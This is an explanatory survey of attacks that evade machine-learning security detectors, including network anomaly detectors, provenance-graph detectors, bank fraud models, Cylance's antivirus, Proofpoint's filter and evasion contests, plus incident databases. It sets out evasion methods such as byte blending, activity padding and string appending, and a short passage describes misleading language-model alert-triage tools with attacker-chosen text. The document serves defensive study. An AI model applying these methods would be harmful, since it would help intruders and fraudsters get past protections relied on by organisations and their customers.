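Network detectors have a similar problem. One of them, PAYL, learns how often each of the 256 possible byte values appears in ordinary packets of a given length. It scores a new packet by how far its byte frequencies differ from the average, and gives more weight to bytes whose frequency normally varies little. Text-based web requests consist mostly of letters, digits and punctuation, so a packet full of machine code gets a high score.

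Kolesnikov, Dagon and Lee (2004), in *Advanced Polymorphic Worms*, described a worm that learned the profile of normal traffic on a computer it had infected and altered its own packets to match. None of the three anomaly detectors they tried, including PAYL, detected it reliably. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, turned the idea into a general method and tested it in more detail.

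The attacker first records normal packets and uses them to build a copy of the detector's profile. The attacker then replaces each byte of the malicious code with one that is common in normal traffic, using a substitution table that the receiving computer can reverse, and adds padding until the byte frequencies match the profile.

The amount of padding depends on the byte that the disguised code overuses most. Suppose normal traffic consists of 50% a, 25% b and 25% c, and the disguised code has eight bytes: three a, three b and two c. The byte b makes up 37.5% of the code, which is 1.5 times its share of normal traffic, so the packet must grow to 8 × 1.5 = 12 bytes. Adding three a and one c gives six a, three b and three c, which matches normal traffic exactly.

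Fogla and colleagues recorded about 15 days of web traffic to their university department. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, which contained more than four million packets, and gave the attacker the last day. The attacker needed only 8 to 14 packets of a given length to build a usable copy of PAYL's profile of normal traffic. The attack exploited a flaw in Microsoft's media server software.

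The baseline was CLET, an existing tool that adds padding but doesn't substitute bytes. PAYL would have caught every attack made with CLET at a threshold that only one normal packet in 10,000 exceeds. The table shows the fewest packets the blending attack had to spread its code across to keep every packet below the threshold.

| Share of normal packets that raise a false alarm | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
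| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 1% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A lower threshold made the attack longer but didn't stop it. No operator could tolerate the 10% rate anyway.

They also attacked a version of PAYL that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes. In general, finding a one-to-one substitution that produces only normal pairs is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But normal traffic varies, so PAYL has to tolerate some deviation, and a quick approximate substitution was enough to evade it. Counting pairs raised the scores of attacks, but it also raised the scores of normal packets, so this version was only slightly better at telling them apart.

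Fogla and colleagues suggest choosing at random the distance between the two bytes in each pair the detector counts, and keeping that distance secret. The detector might count pairs that are seven bytes apart, for example. An attacker wouldn't know which pairs to match. If the defender ran several such models, the attacker would have to match several kinds of pair at once. They report only preliminary results, and the protection lasts only until someone works out or steals the secret.

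The attack assumes that the intruder already controls a computer that communicates with the target. The evidence is also dated, because most web traffic is now encrypted and a detector that counts bytes would have to inspect it after decryption.

### Provenance graphs

Modern detectors on individual computers often use a provenance graph, a record of a computer's activity in which processes, files and network connections are points, and the events between them are links that follow the order of cause and effect. If a browser downloads and starts a program that then contacts an unknown server, the graph connects all three events, even if they happen hours apart.

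The graph should link any filler an intruder adds back to the place where the intruder got in, which seems to solve the problem with system calls. But Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* that detectors lose much of this advantage when they condense the graph.

A graph can have millions of links, so a detector cuts it into small pieces, such as a process together with everything within three steps of it. It then combines the pieces into a fixed-length list of numbers and compares this with the lists from normal graphs. Because the list is made by adding or averaging the pieces, many harmless pieces can outweigh a few malicious ones. And because each piece is small, harmless activity that starts far enough from the break-in shows no sign of where it came from. An intruder can create that distance by having one process start another several times in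 a row.

### How added activity outweighs an attack

A made-up detector counts three kinds of piece in each graph: loading a web page, reading a settings file, and running a program just downloaded from the internet. Its normal profile is (8, 2, 0). It compares each new graph with this profile by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the proportions of two lists of numbers match, regardless of how large the numbers are. A score of 1 means the proportions are identical, and 0 means no kind of piece appears in both lists.

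An attack that reads one settings file and runs three new programs has the counts (0, 1, 3). Its similarity to the profile is

(8×0 + 2×1 + 0×3) / (√68 × √10) = 2 / 26.1 ≈ 0.08

The detector raises an alarm. The attacker then loads 40 web pages and reads nine more settings files, which gives (40, 10, 3). The similarity rises to 340 / 340.9, or about 0.997. The attacker has still run all three malicious programs, without hiding or changing any of them.

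A stricter threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that catches the disguised attack will also raise an alarm on a harmless day when the user reads one more settings file than usual. The counts on that day are (8, 3, 0) and the similarity is about 0.994, which is lower than the attack's.

The comparison is at fault, since the third number alone separates the attack from both the profile and the harmless day. A real detector, however, has no number reserved for malicious events. Unfamiliar events also occur on ordinary days, when users install software or visit new sites, and raising an alarm for each one would overwhelm the people who read the alarms.

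### Tests on five detectors

Goyal and colleagues attacked five detectors of this type. They allowed the attacker to add activity but not to remove any, and only through processes that the attacker already controlled. They assumed that the attacker could read the computer's activity logs to learn what was normal. Three of the detectors needed different kinds of padding:

- StreamSpot adds up all the pieces, giving each the same weight. The attacker copies pieces of normal activity in the order in which they appear in the logs.
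- Unicorn records the relative frequency of each kind of piece and updates it as the graph grows. The attacker has to add activity in the normal proportions and keep them right over time.
- ProvDetector picks the 20 rarest chains of events and raises an alarm if at least three of them look unfamiliar. The attacker finds a chain that is rare but appears in the training data, and repeats it 18 times. At most two places are left for the attack.

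The attack on ProvDetector works differently, by pushing the malicious events out of the summary entirely. The attacker can do this with little effort by exploiting a rule meant to focus on the most suspicious events.

The other two detectors were Pagoda and an autoencoder. Pagoda gives each event a rarity score and averages the scores along each chain of events. For example, if two of a chain's four events are unknown, its average is 0.5, and inserting six familiar events reduces it to 0.2. Pagoda also raises an alarm if the whole graph's score is too high, so the attacker added long, harmless chains to lower that score. The autoencoder averages its descriptions of all the points in the graph, so the attacker added points with normal surroundings.

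The experiments used two public collections. The StreamSpot collection has 100 recordings of an attack through a web browser and 500 of harmless activities, such as watching videos. The other comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which hired professional attackers to break into a small network. Goyal and colleagues used one successful break-in from this collection.

The attack evaded every detector on every graph tested. The table shows how many links the attacker had to add for three of them.

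| Detector | Links added, StreamSpot collection | Links added, DARPA recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StreamSpot | about 300,000 | about 80,000 |
| Unicorn | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The extra 300,000 links brought the attack graphs in the StreamSpot collection up to normal size, since they had only about 28,000 links, compared with 295,000 in an average harmless graph. The method designed for Unicorn also evaded the StreamSpot detector, with only 40,000 links, so the larger figure was due more to inefficient padding than to a strong detector. In the DARPA recording, 80,000 links were less than 2% of the computer's activity.

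The 100% figure is based on only two different break-ins, because the 100 graphs in the StreamSpot collection are repeats of one attack and the DARPA recording adds one more. Both started in the Firefox browser, which contacts many servers and opens many files in normal use. A program with a narrower routine might be harder to imitate. Goyal and colleagues also had to write three of the five detectors themselves, because the original software was unavailable or no longer ran. They consulted the developers of ProvDetector and Pagoda, but their versions may still differ slightly from the originals.

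### When the attacker knows less

Goyal and colleagues then changed the detectors' settings without telling the attacker, varying the size of the pieces in StreamSpot, the length of the summary in Unicorn and the maximum length of the chains in ProvDetector. The old padded attacks still evaded detection every time in 14 of the 15 configurations. The exception was ProvDetector with chains of up to 20 events instead of 10, where the evasion rate fell to 86%. That setting also raised false alarms on 8% of harmless graphs, compared with none at the usual length.

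Longer chains are a plausible defence because they keep more of the link between the padding and the break-in. But the attacker in this test had prepared for chains of 10, and one who knew the chains were longer could have put more steps between the break-in and the padding.

Running several detectors at once didn't help much either. On the DARPA recording, the attacker tried to evade StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector together. The attacker failed when padding for Unicorn first and ProvDetector second, because the chains inserted for ProvDetector disturbed the proportions that Unicorn and StreamSpot measured. Padding in the reverse order evaded all three.

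The tests described so far altered recorded graphs. To check that an intruder could produce the padding on a real computer, Goyal and colleagues attacked a virtual machine running Firefox. They trained the detectors on visits to YouTube and CNN. After breaking in, the attacker ran a short program that visited legitimate websites and then carried out the rest of the attack.

An attacker who had read the logs evaded all three detectors. Another attacker, who knew only that Firefox was running, evaded StreamSpot and Unicorn by visiting other popular websites. ProvDetector raised no alarm either, but some of the added visits appeared among its 20 rarest chains. The second attack is the most convincing part of the study because the attacker didn't need to calculate exact links, as visiting websites produced roughly the right ones. However, the machine had a very simple routine, and the visits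 would also leave traces in other records, such as a company's web filter logs.

### A general attack that failed

Goyal and colleagues also tried RL-S2V, a general method for fooling models that classify graphs. It uses reinforcement learning to find links whose addition changes the model's classification, and needs no knowledge of provenance graphs. They ran it against StreamSpot, the fastest of their detectors to query, on one attack graph.

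They ran it for seven days at each of five sizes, from one added link to 100,000, and it never evaded the detector. Memory was the main obstacle. The method stores its past attempts, and at its usual settings the largest size would have needed about 10,000 gigabytes, while the server had 64. After they stored fewer attempts so that it would fit, each trial at that size still took nearly 17 minutes, which allowed only 604 trials in a week. Their own method built a successful attack with 300,000 added links in under two seconds.

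This result is not a sign that StreamSpot resists automated attacks. RL-S2V's developers had used it only to add a single link, and told Goyal and colleagues that it was unlikely to work here. Similarly, the neural PDF detectors seemed robust until Biggio and colleagues used a more suitable attack.

### Defences against added activity

Goyal and colleagues suggest judging smaller parts of the graph, such as single processes, instead of the whole. In the made-up example, loading 40 web pages elsewhere would not affect a detector that examined each of the three new programs separately. The detector would also identify which process an analyst should look at, which a verdict on the whole computer does not.

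This works only if the attacker can't pad the part that the detector judges. Many such detectors describe a process by averaging information about its neighbours in the graph. If the malicious process has the counts (0, 1, 3) and the attacker makes it load the 40 web pages and read the settings files, its description becomes (40, 10, 3) and the earlier arithmetic applies unchanged. A 2023 attack against whole graphs wouldn't test this, because its padding was several steps away from the malicious process.

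They also suggest using the root cause, the event that started a chain of activity. R-CAID, which Goyal, Wang and Bates presented in 2024, links each process directly to its root causes, however many steps lie between them. An intruder can add later events but can't change how the break-in began. This defence is stronger than using longer chains because extra steps no longer hide the connection. It is probably weakest when the root cause is a browser, since browsers also start much normal activity.

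MirGuard, a detector from 2025, changes the training instead. It makes altered copies of normal provenance graphs, under rules that keep the order of cause and effect possible, and trains a model to give each graph and its copies similar summaries. The aim is to make the model less sensitive to harmless variation and better at picking out manipulation. As with adversarial training, the model may handle the kinds of padding its designers anticipated well but fail against others.

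A test of any of these defences proves little unless it includes an adaptive attack, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by breaking 13 image defences. The padded graphs from 2023 exploit how five detectors summarise activity, so a new detector may catch them only because it uses a different summary. An adapted attack would pad the malicious process directly if the detector judges processes, choose an entry point with varied normal behaviour if it uses root causes, and search for additions outside the training rules if it has learned from altered graphs.

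As with a monotonic classifier, an attacker can't evade rules that look for specific malicious behaviour by adding normal activity, because the malicious behaviour still matches. Goyal and colleagues point out that these rules produce many false alarms, and that analysts may then leave real attacks uninvestigated, as happened at the retailer Target in 2013. The rules are also less effective against intruders who use a system's own tools, since administrators run the same commands.

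### Payments that match a customer's spending

Banks also use anomaly detection, comparing each payment with the customer's past spending. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, tested how a thief with access to someone's account could choose payments that look ordinary. The simulated attacker trains a substitute model, checks each planned payment against it, and submits only those the model accepts. The researchers used real bank transaction data and varied how much the attacker knew about the bank's system.

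A detector may also use totals and averages of the customer's payments over the past day or month. Each new payment changes several of these at once, so the thief can't set them separately, as with the linked measurements of a network connection. The thief also can't delete the customer's earlier payments from the record.

Imitating normal behaviour limits a thief more than it limits an intruder who pads a provenance graph. Suppose a bank raises an alarm when a customer's payments exceed €300 in a day, and a thief wants €5,000. A single transfer would set off the alarm. Payments of €300 a day would take 17 days, and on any of them the customer might check the account and report the theft. The thief has to give up part of the money because the detector measures the amount paid, whereas the intruder can add 40 web pages to the graph and still run all three malicious programs.

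The limit protects each customer better than it protects the bank. A thief with access to 1,000 accounts could take €300 from each in one day, or €300,000 in total, without exceeding any customer's limit. To catch this, the bank would have to compare payments across accounts, for example by looking for many customers who start paying the same recipient. The thief can respond by using more recipients, but would have to recruit more people or open more accounts to receive the money.

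## Tests of commercial security products and evasion contests

Many of the detectors described so far were models that researchers had trained themselves. Commercial products also contain rules, exceptions and updates that outsiders don't know about. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, attacked CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product made by BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance. The product uses a neural network to separate harmful Windows programs from harmless ones.

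According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, two researchers took about a week to analyze Cylance's product, attack it and write up the results. They wanted to test a company that relied almost entirely on machine learning, and Cylance's product was easy to download. They also tried to get a product from its competitor CrowdStrike, but that was harder.

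### The antivirus model and the video game

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes the attack step by step. Cylance's product scores each program from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless) and writes the score to a log. Ashkenazy and Zini first changed one byte of Mimikatz, a tool that steals Windows passwords. The product scored the modified file at −852 and detected it.

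The model was part of the software on every customer's computer. Ashkenazy and Zini wrote a small program that loaded the product's own scoring component, which let them score any number of files without sending anything to the company. They then worked out how the component calculates a score. It turns a file's properties, such as its date and the text it contains, into 7,000 features. Three rounds of matrix multiplication then turn these into 256 numbers, another 256, and finally one.

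A second mechanism can override that score if the file closely resembles one of a list of a few dozen known families of programs. One entry on the list was named after an online game. Ashkenazy and Zini guessed that the model had misclassified some programs and that the developers had added the list as a quick fix.

Ashkenazy and Zini first planned to make malware resemble an entry on the list of exceptions, but gave this up because the comparison uses thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. Text was much easier to change. The product extracts every string (a run of readable characters) from a file and checks it against a list of strings that the model knows, and each match changes some of the features. Ashkenazy and Zini suspected that the developers had retrained the model after adding the game to the exceptions, and that the model might now treat the game's text as a strong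 sign of harmlessness. They bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text from its main program, and added it to the end of the Mimikatz file. The file's score rose from −852 to +999. They later cut the addition to about 60 kilobytes by keeping only the strings on the model's list.

The added text didn't affect how Mimikatz ran, but the model counted the strings as evidence that a file was benign wherever they appeared, whether or not the program used them. The product's internal score lies between −1 and 1, which suggests that its last step is tanh, a function that maps any total into that range. If so, the total for Mimikatz was about −1.3 before the change and +4.9 after it. The added text contributed about 6.2, roughly five times as much as all the evidence of malice. In a monotonic classifier, the added text would not have raised the score.

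In September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that text from many other games worked just as well, so the explanation based on one favoured game may be too simple. The model had probably learned to treat text common in games as a sign that a file was safe, and the exception list had merely led the researchers to this weakness.

### Success rates from 50% to 100%

Ashkenazy and Zini got all ten of the most common malware threats of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, past Cylance's model. They also tried 384 malicious files from online collections. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* gives a success rate of over 83% for these files. The rate reached 88.5% when Ashkenazy and Zini added the text several times. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, gives 84%. CERT/CC, a centre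 at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notes on software flaws, reports Cylance's own, much lower figure in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

| Success rate | Files | Who tested them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Ten most common threats | Skylight Cyber |
| 88.5% | 384 files, text added several times | Skylight Cyber |
| Over 83% | 384 files | Skylight Cyber, as Security Affairs reports |
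| About 85% | Known malware | Skylight Cyber, as CERT/CC reports |
| 50% | Not stated | Cylance |

Only the 50% figure comes from a separate test, in which Cylance may have used different malware or added the text only once. The figures between 83% and 85% probably describe the same files as the 88.5%, with the text added only once. A true rate as low as about 74% could still produce ten successes out of ten, so the first row doesn't conflict with the others.

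The difference between the two rates matters much less to an attacker than to a company that wants to know how much altered malware its antivirus would still catch, because the attacker can score files on a private copy of the product and send out only those that pass. Even at a 50% success rate, someone with three unrelated malicious programs would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one through. CERT/CC concluded that the attack would take little effort at either rate, because the attacker only has to add text, not rewrite the malware.

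### The fix and the quarrel over disclosure

BlackBerry (2019) first confirmed that the attack could get past the product's anti-malware component. On 21 July, three days after the publication, BlackBerry (2019) said more narrowly that it could get past one of several anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", and denied that it was a universal bypass.

Skylight Cyber's claim that the method was universal was too strong, since the product still detected 44 of the 384 files. But Ashkenazy and Zini had also run altered files on virtual machines with the product installed, and it didn't block them. This is evidence against the vendor's suggestion that the product's other components would have stopped the malware, though it is limited because the post doesn't say how many files they ran.

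BlackBerry changed the software that reads files to detect manipulated features, changed the model to notice when a few features have too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Ashkenazy had told SearchSecurity that the company could quickly block the known text, but that the block would be easy to defeat. He thought a real solution would require relying much less on strings, retraining the model and checking it thoroughly.

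CERT/CC expected the fix to stop the published strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It based this view on successful attacks against neural networks for images and said it knew of no public evidence about files. However, researchers had published attacks in 2018 on MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed users to the patch and to workarounds.

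The company then asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to test the fixed product. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs altered widespread malware with the original method and some others, and that the product's machine-learning features detected every version. The announcement doesn't give the number of files or the false alarm rate, which matters because a model that gives less weight to harmless text may again block harmless programs. On 7 September Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition, which the company sold under another name. The company had said the business edition was safe, but Skylight Cyber couldn't check this.

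Skylight Cyber did not warn Cylance before publishing. Ashkenazy said he and Zini didn't regard the method as a software vulnerability, and they gave Cylance the technical details afterwards. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Easily Trick Security Firm Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*, they withheld the game's name so that the company could fix the problem first. Loeb called the disclosure "completely irresponsible" and thought it had cost the firm credibility.

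The July post described the method but left out the strings that made it work. The September update is harder to defend, because Skylight Cyber published the strings while saying that the home edition was still open to attack. The vendor might have fixed the business edition more slowly without public pressure, but home users had no simple way to protect themselves.

### Proofpoint's exposed scores

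An attacker who can't install a security product may still be able to copy its model. Will Pearce and Nick Landers did this in 2019 with Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters companies' incoming mail. The product wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official US record of the flaw, explains that an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the model on them, and use the copy to write malicious emails that score well.

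In the invented spam filter from earlier, a sender who knows that a message scored 6, and that the same message with "meeting" added scored 5, can tell that "meeting" has a weight of −1. If the sender knew only that the filter had blocked both messages, they could not work out the weight. With enough scored messages, a program can estimate the weights of thousands of words. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a public collection of AI vulnerabilities, reports that emails written with the help of a copy of Proofpoint's filter got past the live system.

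Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that the copied engine detects spam and that customers commonly use it with another scoring service. That service may therefore still catch a message that gets past the copied engine. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low, on the newer of two scales.

Removing the scores before a message leaves the company's control would stop outsiders from collecting new ones, but an existing copy of the model would remain useful until the vendor changed the original substantially.

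### Malware contests

Contests let many attackers try the same detectors under the same rules. Hyrum Anderson and a colleague started the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) in 2019. Contestants had to alter malware so that it got past learned detectors but still worked. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* describes a second track, added in 2020, in which contestants submitted detectors for others to attack.

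In one evasion contest, detectors had to catch at least 90% of malware, raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless files, and answer within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs and could see the probability each detector assigned to an altered file being malicious. Apruzzese and colleagues, including Anderson, describe how the winners on each side succeeded.

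Quiring and colleagues won the defence track. Their detector combined known signatures, a learned model that inspects a file without running it, and a layer designed to detect attackers sending repeated queries. It stopped 77% of the submitted malware. Ceschin and colleagues won the attack track by getting all 50 programs past every detector, including Quiring's. They put each malicious program inside another program, which hid most of the features the detectors had learned to recognise. They used no gradients and described their techniques as known and simple.

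The 77% figure averages results from strong and weak attackers, and most of those the detector stopped were presumably weaker than the winners. A company faces a similar range of attackers, so the figure is a reasonable guide to everyday protection. But one skilled team got everything past the detector, and it could share or sell its method.

In the 2021 MLSEC contest, no attacker achieved a perfect score against the six qualifying detectors. The best contestants got between 25 and 32 programs past all six, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021). Contestants submitted almost 90,000 altered files, and the best detectors missed fewer than 0.2% of them.

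Success rates also differed widely between attackers, which that small share doesn't show. The winners used 600 queries for 196 evasions, about one in three, so other contestants must have sent huge numbers of files that failed. Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, won both the attack and defence tracks. CUJO AI says that knowing their own detector gave them a slight edge as attackers. The detectors may have improved since 2020, but the attackers and the rules also changed, so the contests don't show by how much.

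The contests allowed a false alarm rate of up to 1%, which is probably too high for a commercial product. A product that flagged fewer files to reduce false alarms would be easier to evade if the learned model were its only defence. However, a malicious program hidden inside another one still has to run, so a product that also monitors running programs has another chance to detect it.

### The phishing contest of 2021

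CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that the organisers added a phishing track that year because web pages are easier to edit than Windows programs. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced that the contest would run from 6 August to 17 September.

Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the code of each page without changing how it looked in a browser. CUJO AI had built seven detectors for the contest, and each gave a page a probability of being phishing. A page evaded a detector if the probability was below 0.1, so a perfect score was 70 evasions, which four teams reached. Ties went to the contestant with fewer queries.

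| Place | Team | Queries | Queries per evasion | First and last submission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Two people from Kaspersky | 320 | 4.6 | Days 31 and 42 |
| 2 | Not identified | 343 | 4.9 | Days 31 and 41 |
| 3 | One person | 608 | 8.7 | Days 5 and 12 |
| 4 | Not identified, probably automated | 9,982 | 143 | Days 17 and 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries. The two winners used 47% fewer queries than the person in third place, but they finished after 42 days and that person finished after 12. Counted as person-days, the winners spent 84 to the third-place entrant's 12, or seven times as much. The fourth team sent 31 times as many queries as the winners but probably did far less work by hand.

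Calendar days don't measure work either, since the winners made no submission until day 31 and may have spent much of the time on other things. Apruzzese and colleagues had the dates of complete submissions but not of the individual queries before them. The comparison shows that an attack with fewer queries can involve more human effort, but not exactly how much more.

The public leaderboard also affected how people attacked, because it showed everyone's scores and query counts. From day 12, the other teams knew that they had to use fewer than 608 queries to win. The Kaspersky team said it had planned to copy the detectors, much as Pearce and Landers copied Proofpoint's model, but changed its plan when it saw that the leader had used only 343 queries, because copying takes many. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt part of this account. The team submitted nine successful pages only seven hours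 after the 343 appeared, so it had probably done most of the work before then. They still think that the winners and the runners-up used so few queries partly because the person in third place had set a target.

Expertise helped the leading teams use few queries. Apruzzese and colleagues credit the winners with sophisticated changes that required detailed knowledge of how web pages work. Yet Kaspersky describes both members of its phishing team as data scientists, so people with a machine learning background can acquire that knowledge. The company's malware team had a security expert and two data scientists but was not among the prizewinners.

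Whether a real attacker needs to limit queries depends on the defence. If a service blocks anyone who sends more than 500 test pages in a month, only the first two teams' methods would work. If nobody monitors the queries, the automated method probably takes the least effort. In 2022 the organisers stopped counting queries towards the score. The phishing track received 78,214 requests, and the winner wasn't the contestant who sent the most, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022).

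Contestants could see the probability the detectors assigned to each page, which made the contest easier than a real attack, where a phisher usually learns only that a page has stopped attracting victims. But the contest was harder in one way, because contestants had to keep the page looking the same, whereas a phisher can make any change that victims will accept.

### Tests of whole products

The contests tested models in isolation. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that works for the US government, tests complete products in its yearly ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations and publishes the results. The evaluations imitate the techniques of real groups of attackers. *Game of clones* (2025), by Sophos, a security company that took part in the 2025 round, explains that the emulated attacks run from the first break-in, through movement between computers, to the final damage.

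This design can show whether a product detects an intruder at any point, even if its file scanner misses the malware. An altered file like those from Skylight Cyber might get past the scanner but trigger an alarm when it tries to steal passwords. But emulating known techniques is not an adaptive attack, so a product could detect every step and still have a weakness like the game text, which nobody would find without examining that particular model.

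Some security teams now use language models to sort alerts. These tools need additional testing because an attacker can choose some of the text they read, such as a file name or email subject, and could use it to make an alert look routine. A useful test would run the same attack with and without misleading text and compare how often the tool dismissed the alert. It would also include harmless alerts, to check that the tool doesn't avoid missing attacks simply by passing everything to an analyst, which would save no work.

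### Why these tests don't measure how common attacks are

A successful test proves that an attack is possible and gives an idea of how much effort it takes. Ashkenazy and Zini, who said they were not AI experts, needed a week, and a capable criminal could probably have done the same. However, they chose Cylance because it was easy to get and suited their question, so their success doesn't show what share of products has a similar weakness. Ashkenazy suspected that some other antivirus products that rely heavily on AI might have one, but he had not tested them. Researchers also have less reason to publish failed attacks, so products as a group may look weaker than they are.

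Whether criminals use such an attack also depends on their alternatives. Skylight Cyber says its staff had always been able to alter a particular program by hand until it got past a particular antivirus product. With the game text, they didn't have to repeat that work for each program, so it would help someone with hundreds of malicious files much more than someone with one.

Public records can make these attacks seem more common than they are if researchers' demonstrations are counted as crimes. CERT/CC's note lists Dridex, Gh0stRAT and Zeus, three well-known kinds of malware, as evading Cylance's product, but the files were ones that researchers had altered. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and failures involving AI, includes Skylight Cyber's post. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems includes the Proofpoint case, which is labelled an exercise in PromptRiskDB's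 copy of the entry, *ProofPoint Evasion*.

The Cylance case would allow a more direct measurement, because the added text is easy to recognise. An antivirus company could search the malware it has collected from customers' computers for files that end with the game's strings. Files from before 18 July 2019 would show that criminals had found the weakness first. The timing of any rise after 7 September, when Skylight Cyber published the strings, would show how quickly criminals copy a published attack.

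## Records of real attacks

Security companies' logs contain inputs made by criminals, which contests and staged tests can't provide. Apruzzese and colleagues searched one such company's July 2022 logs from a commercial phishing detector for adversarial examples.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The detector analyses pictures of web pages. It calculates one score from the results of several image classifiers, which have different tasks, such as recognising a logo, comparing a page's appearance with a known brand's, or finding a form that asks for input. It blocks or allows most pages automatically, sends uncertain cases to human analysts, and learns from their verdicts.

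The search covered pages imitating the 40 web domains that phishers copied most in July. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after reviewing 4,600 pages. They discarded the others because those pages simply differed from the training data. For example, some brands had a new logo, and Netflix kept changing its background.

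| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because many pages used more than one tactic. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking make it harder for software to read the company's name in the picture. Phishers have used these tricks for decades, and the noisy image spam described earlier relied on the same weakness.

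If the unreviewed half of the pile had a similar share of evasive pages, the month's total was about 200, or at most about one in a thousand of everything the detector processed. Apruzzese and colleagues have published the 100 screenshots so that others can check their judgements.

None of the tactics looks like the output of a gradient calculation, but the researchers say they can't be certain, because a finished page doesn't show how it was made. A phisher could have blurred a logo on a hunch, after trying several versions, or because a program had found that blurring lowered the score from a substitute model. Forensic methods may one day distinguish these cases, but for now only the attacker could confirm which one applies.

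They argue that phishers have little reason to use more laborious tactics because simple ones work. Phishers also get very poor feedback. To find out whether the detector had flagged a page, they would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page themselves, and wait for it to appear on the blocklist.

This argument is plausible, but the count supports only limited conclusions because the researchers chose all 100 pages from those the detector was unsure about. As Biggio and Roli pointed out, a sensible attacker who could calculate the detector's score would push it well into the harmless range, and the detector would then allow the page without sending it to an analyst. The study is good evidence that crude tactics are common among pages that partly succeed, but it provides almost no evidence about pages that succeeded completely.

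Partial success may not have helped the phishers much. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the same study. It adds that the altered logos evaded the model that compares a page's appearance with a brand's, but that other parts of the system still flagged the pages.

### Counting cases in public databases

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Even if all eight were different reports, they would make up only 0.5% of the total.

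A keyword search finds only reports that use researchers' terms, and a journalist writing about a man who fooled an identity check with a wig would probably not call it an evasion attack. Some reports also describe demonstrations by researchers, such as Skylight Cyber's attack on Cylance. The count could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of crime.

MITRE's catalogue is more useful because it labels each case as either an incident or an exercise. Of the 68 case studies in its July 2026 release, 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises, mostly demonstrations by researchers and security companies. Each case also lists the techniques used, which can include evading an AI model. Among the first 38 cases, 16 list evasion. Twelve of those are exercises, and the other four are incidents that differ greatly from one another.

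| Incident | What the attackers presented | What MITRE records as the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax fraud in Shanghai, from 2018 | Videos made from photographs of other people | $77 million collected |
| Benefit fraud in California, 2020–2021 | Forged driving licences and matching selfies | At least $3.4 million paid out |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Altered logos | One model evaded, pages still flagged |
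| ProKYC, a tool for sale, 2024 | Forged documents and matching fake videos | No losses stated |

The other 30 cases include seven incidents. Judging by their descriptions, only one, discussed below, was an attempt to mislead a malware detector. In another, a criminal group bypassed the content safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

No incident on this list involves a calculated perturbation, but some exercises do. Kaspersky's researchers used gradients to get most of their altered malware past one of the company's own models, and a MITRE team fooled a commercial face identification service with a printed pattern. Such methods can therefore work on products, but it is unclear whether criminals have used them without anyone noticing.

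The numbers in the catalogue can't be turned into rates because the cases aren't comparable. One incident covers 100 phishing pages and another covers at least 180 false benefit claims. The ProKYC case describes how a buyer could use the tool, not a particular fraud. The catalogue also labels outside researchers' discovery that Clearview AI had left its source code exposed as an incident. Adding MITRE's phishing incident to the results of the phishing study would count the same pages twice.

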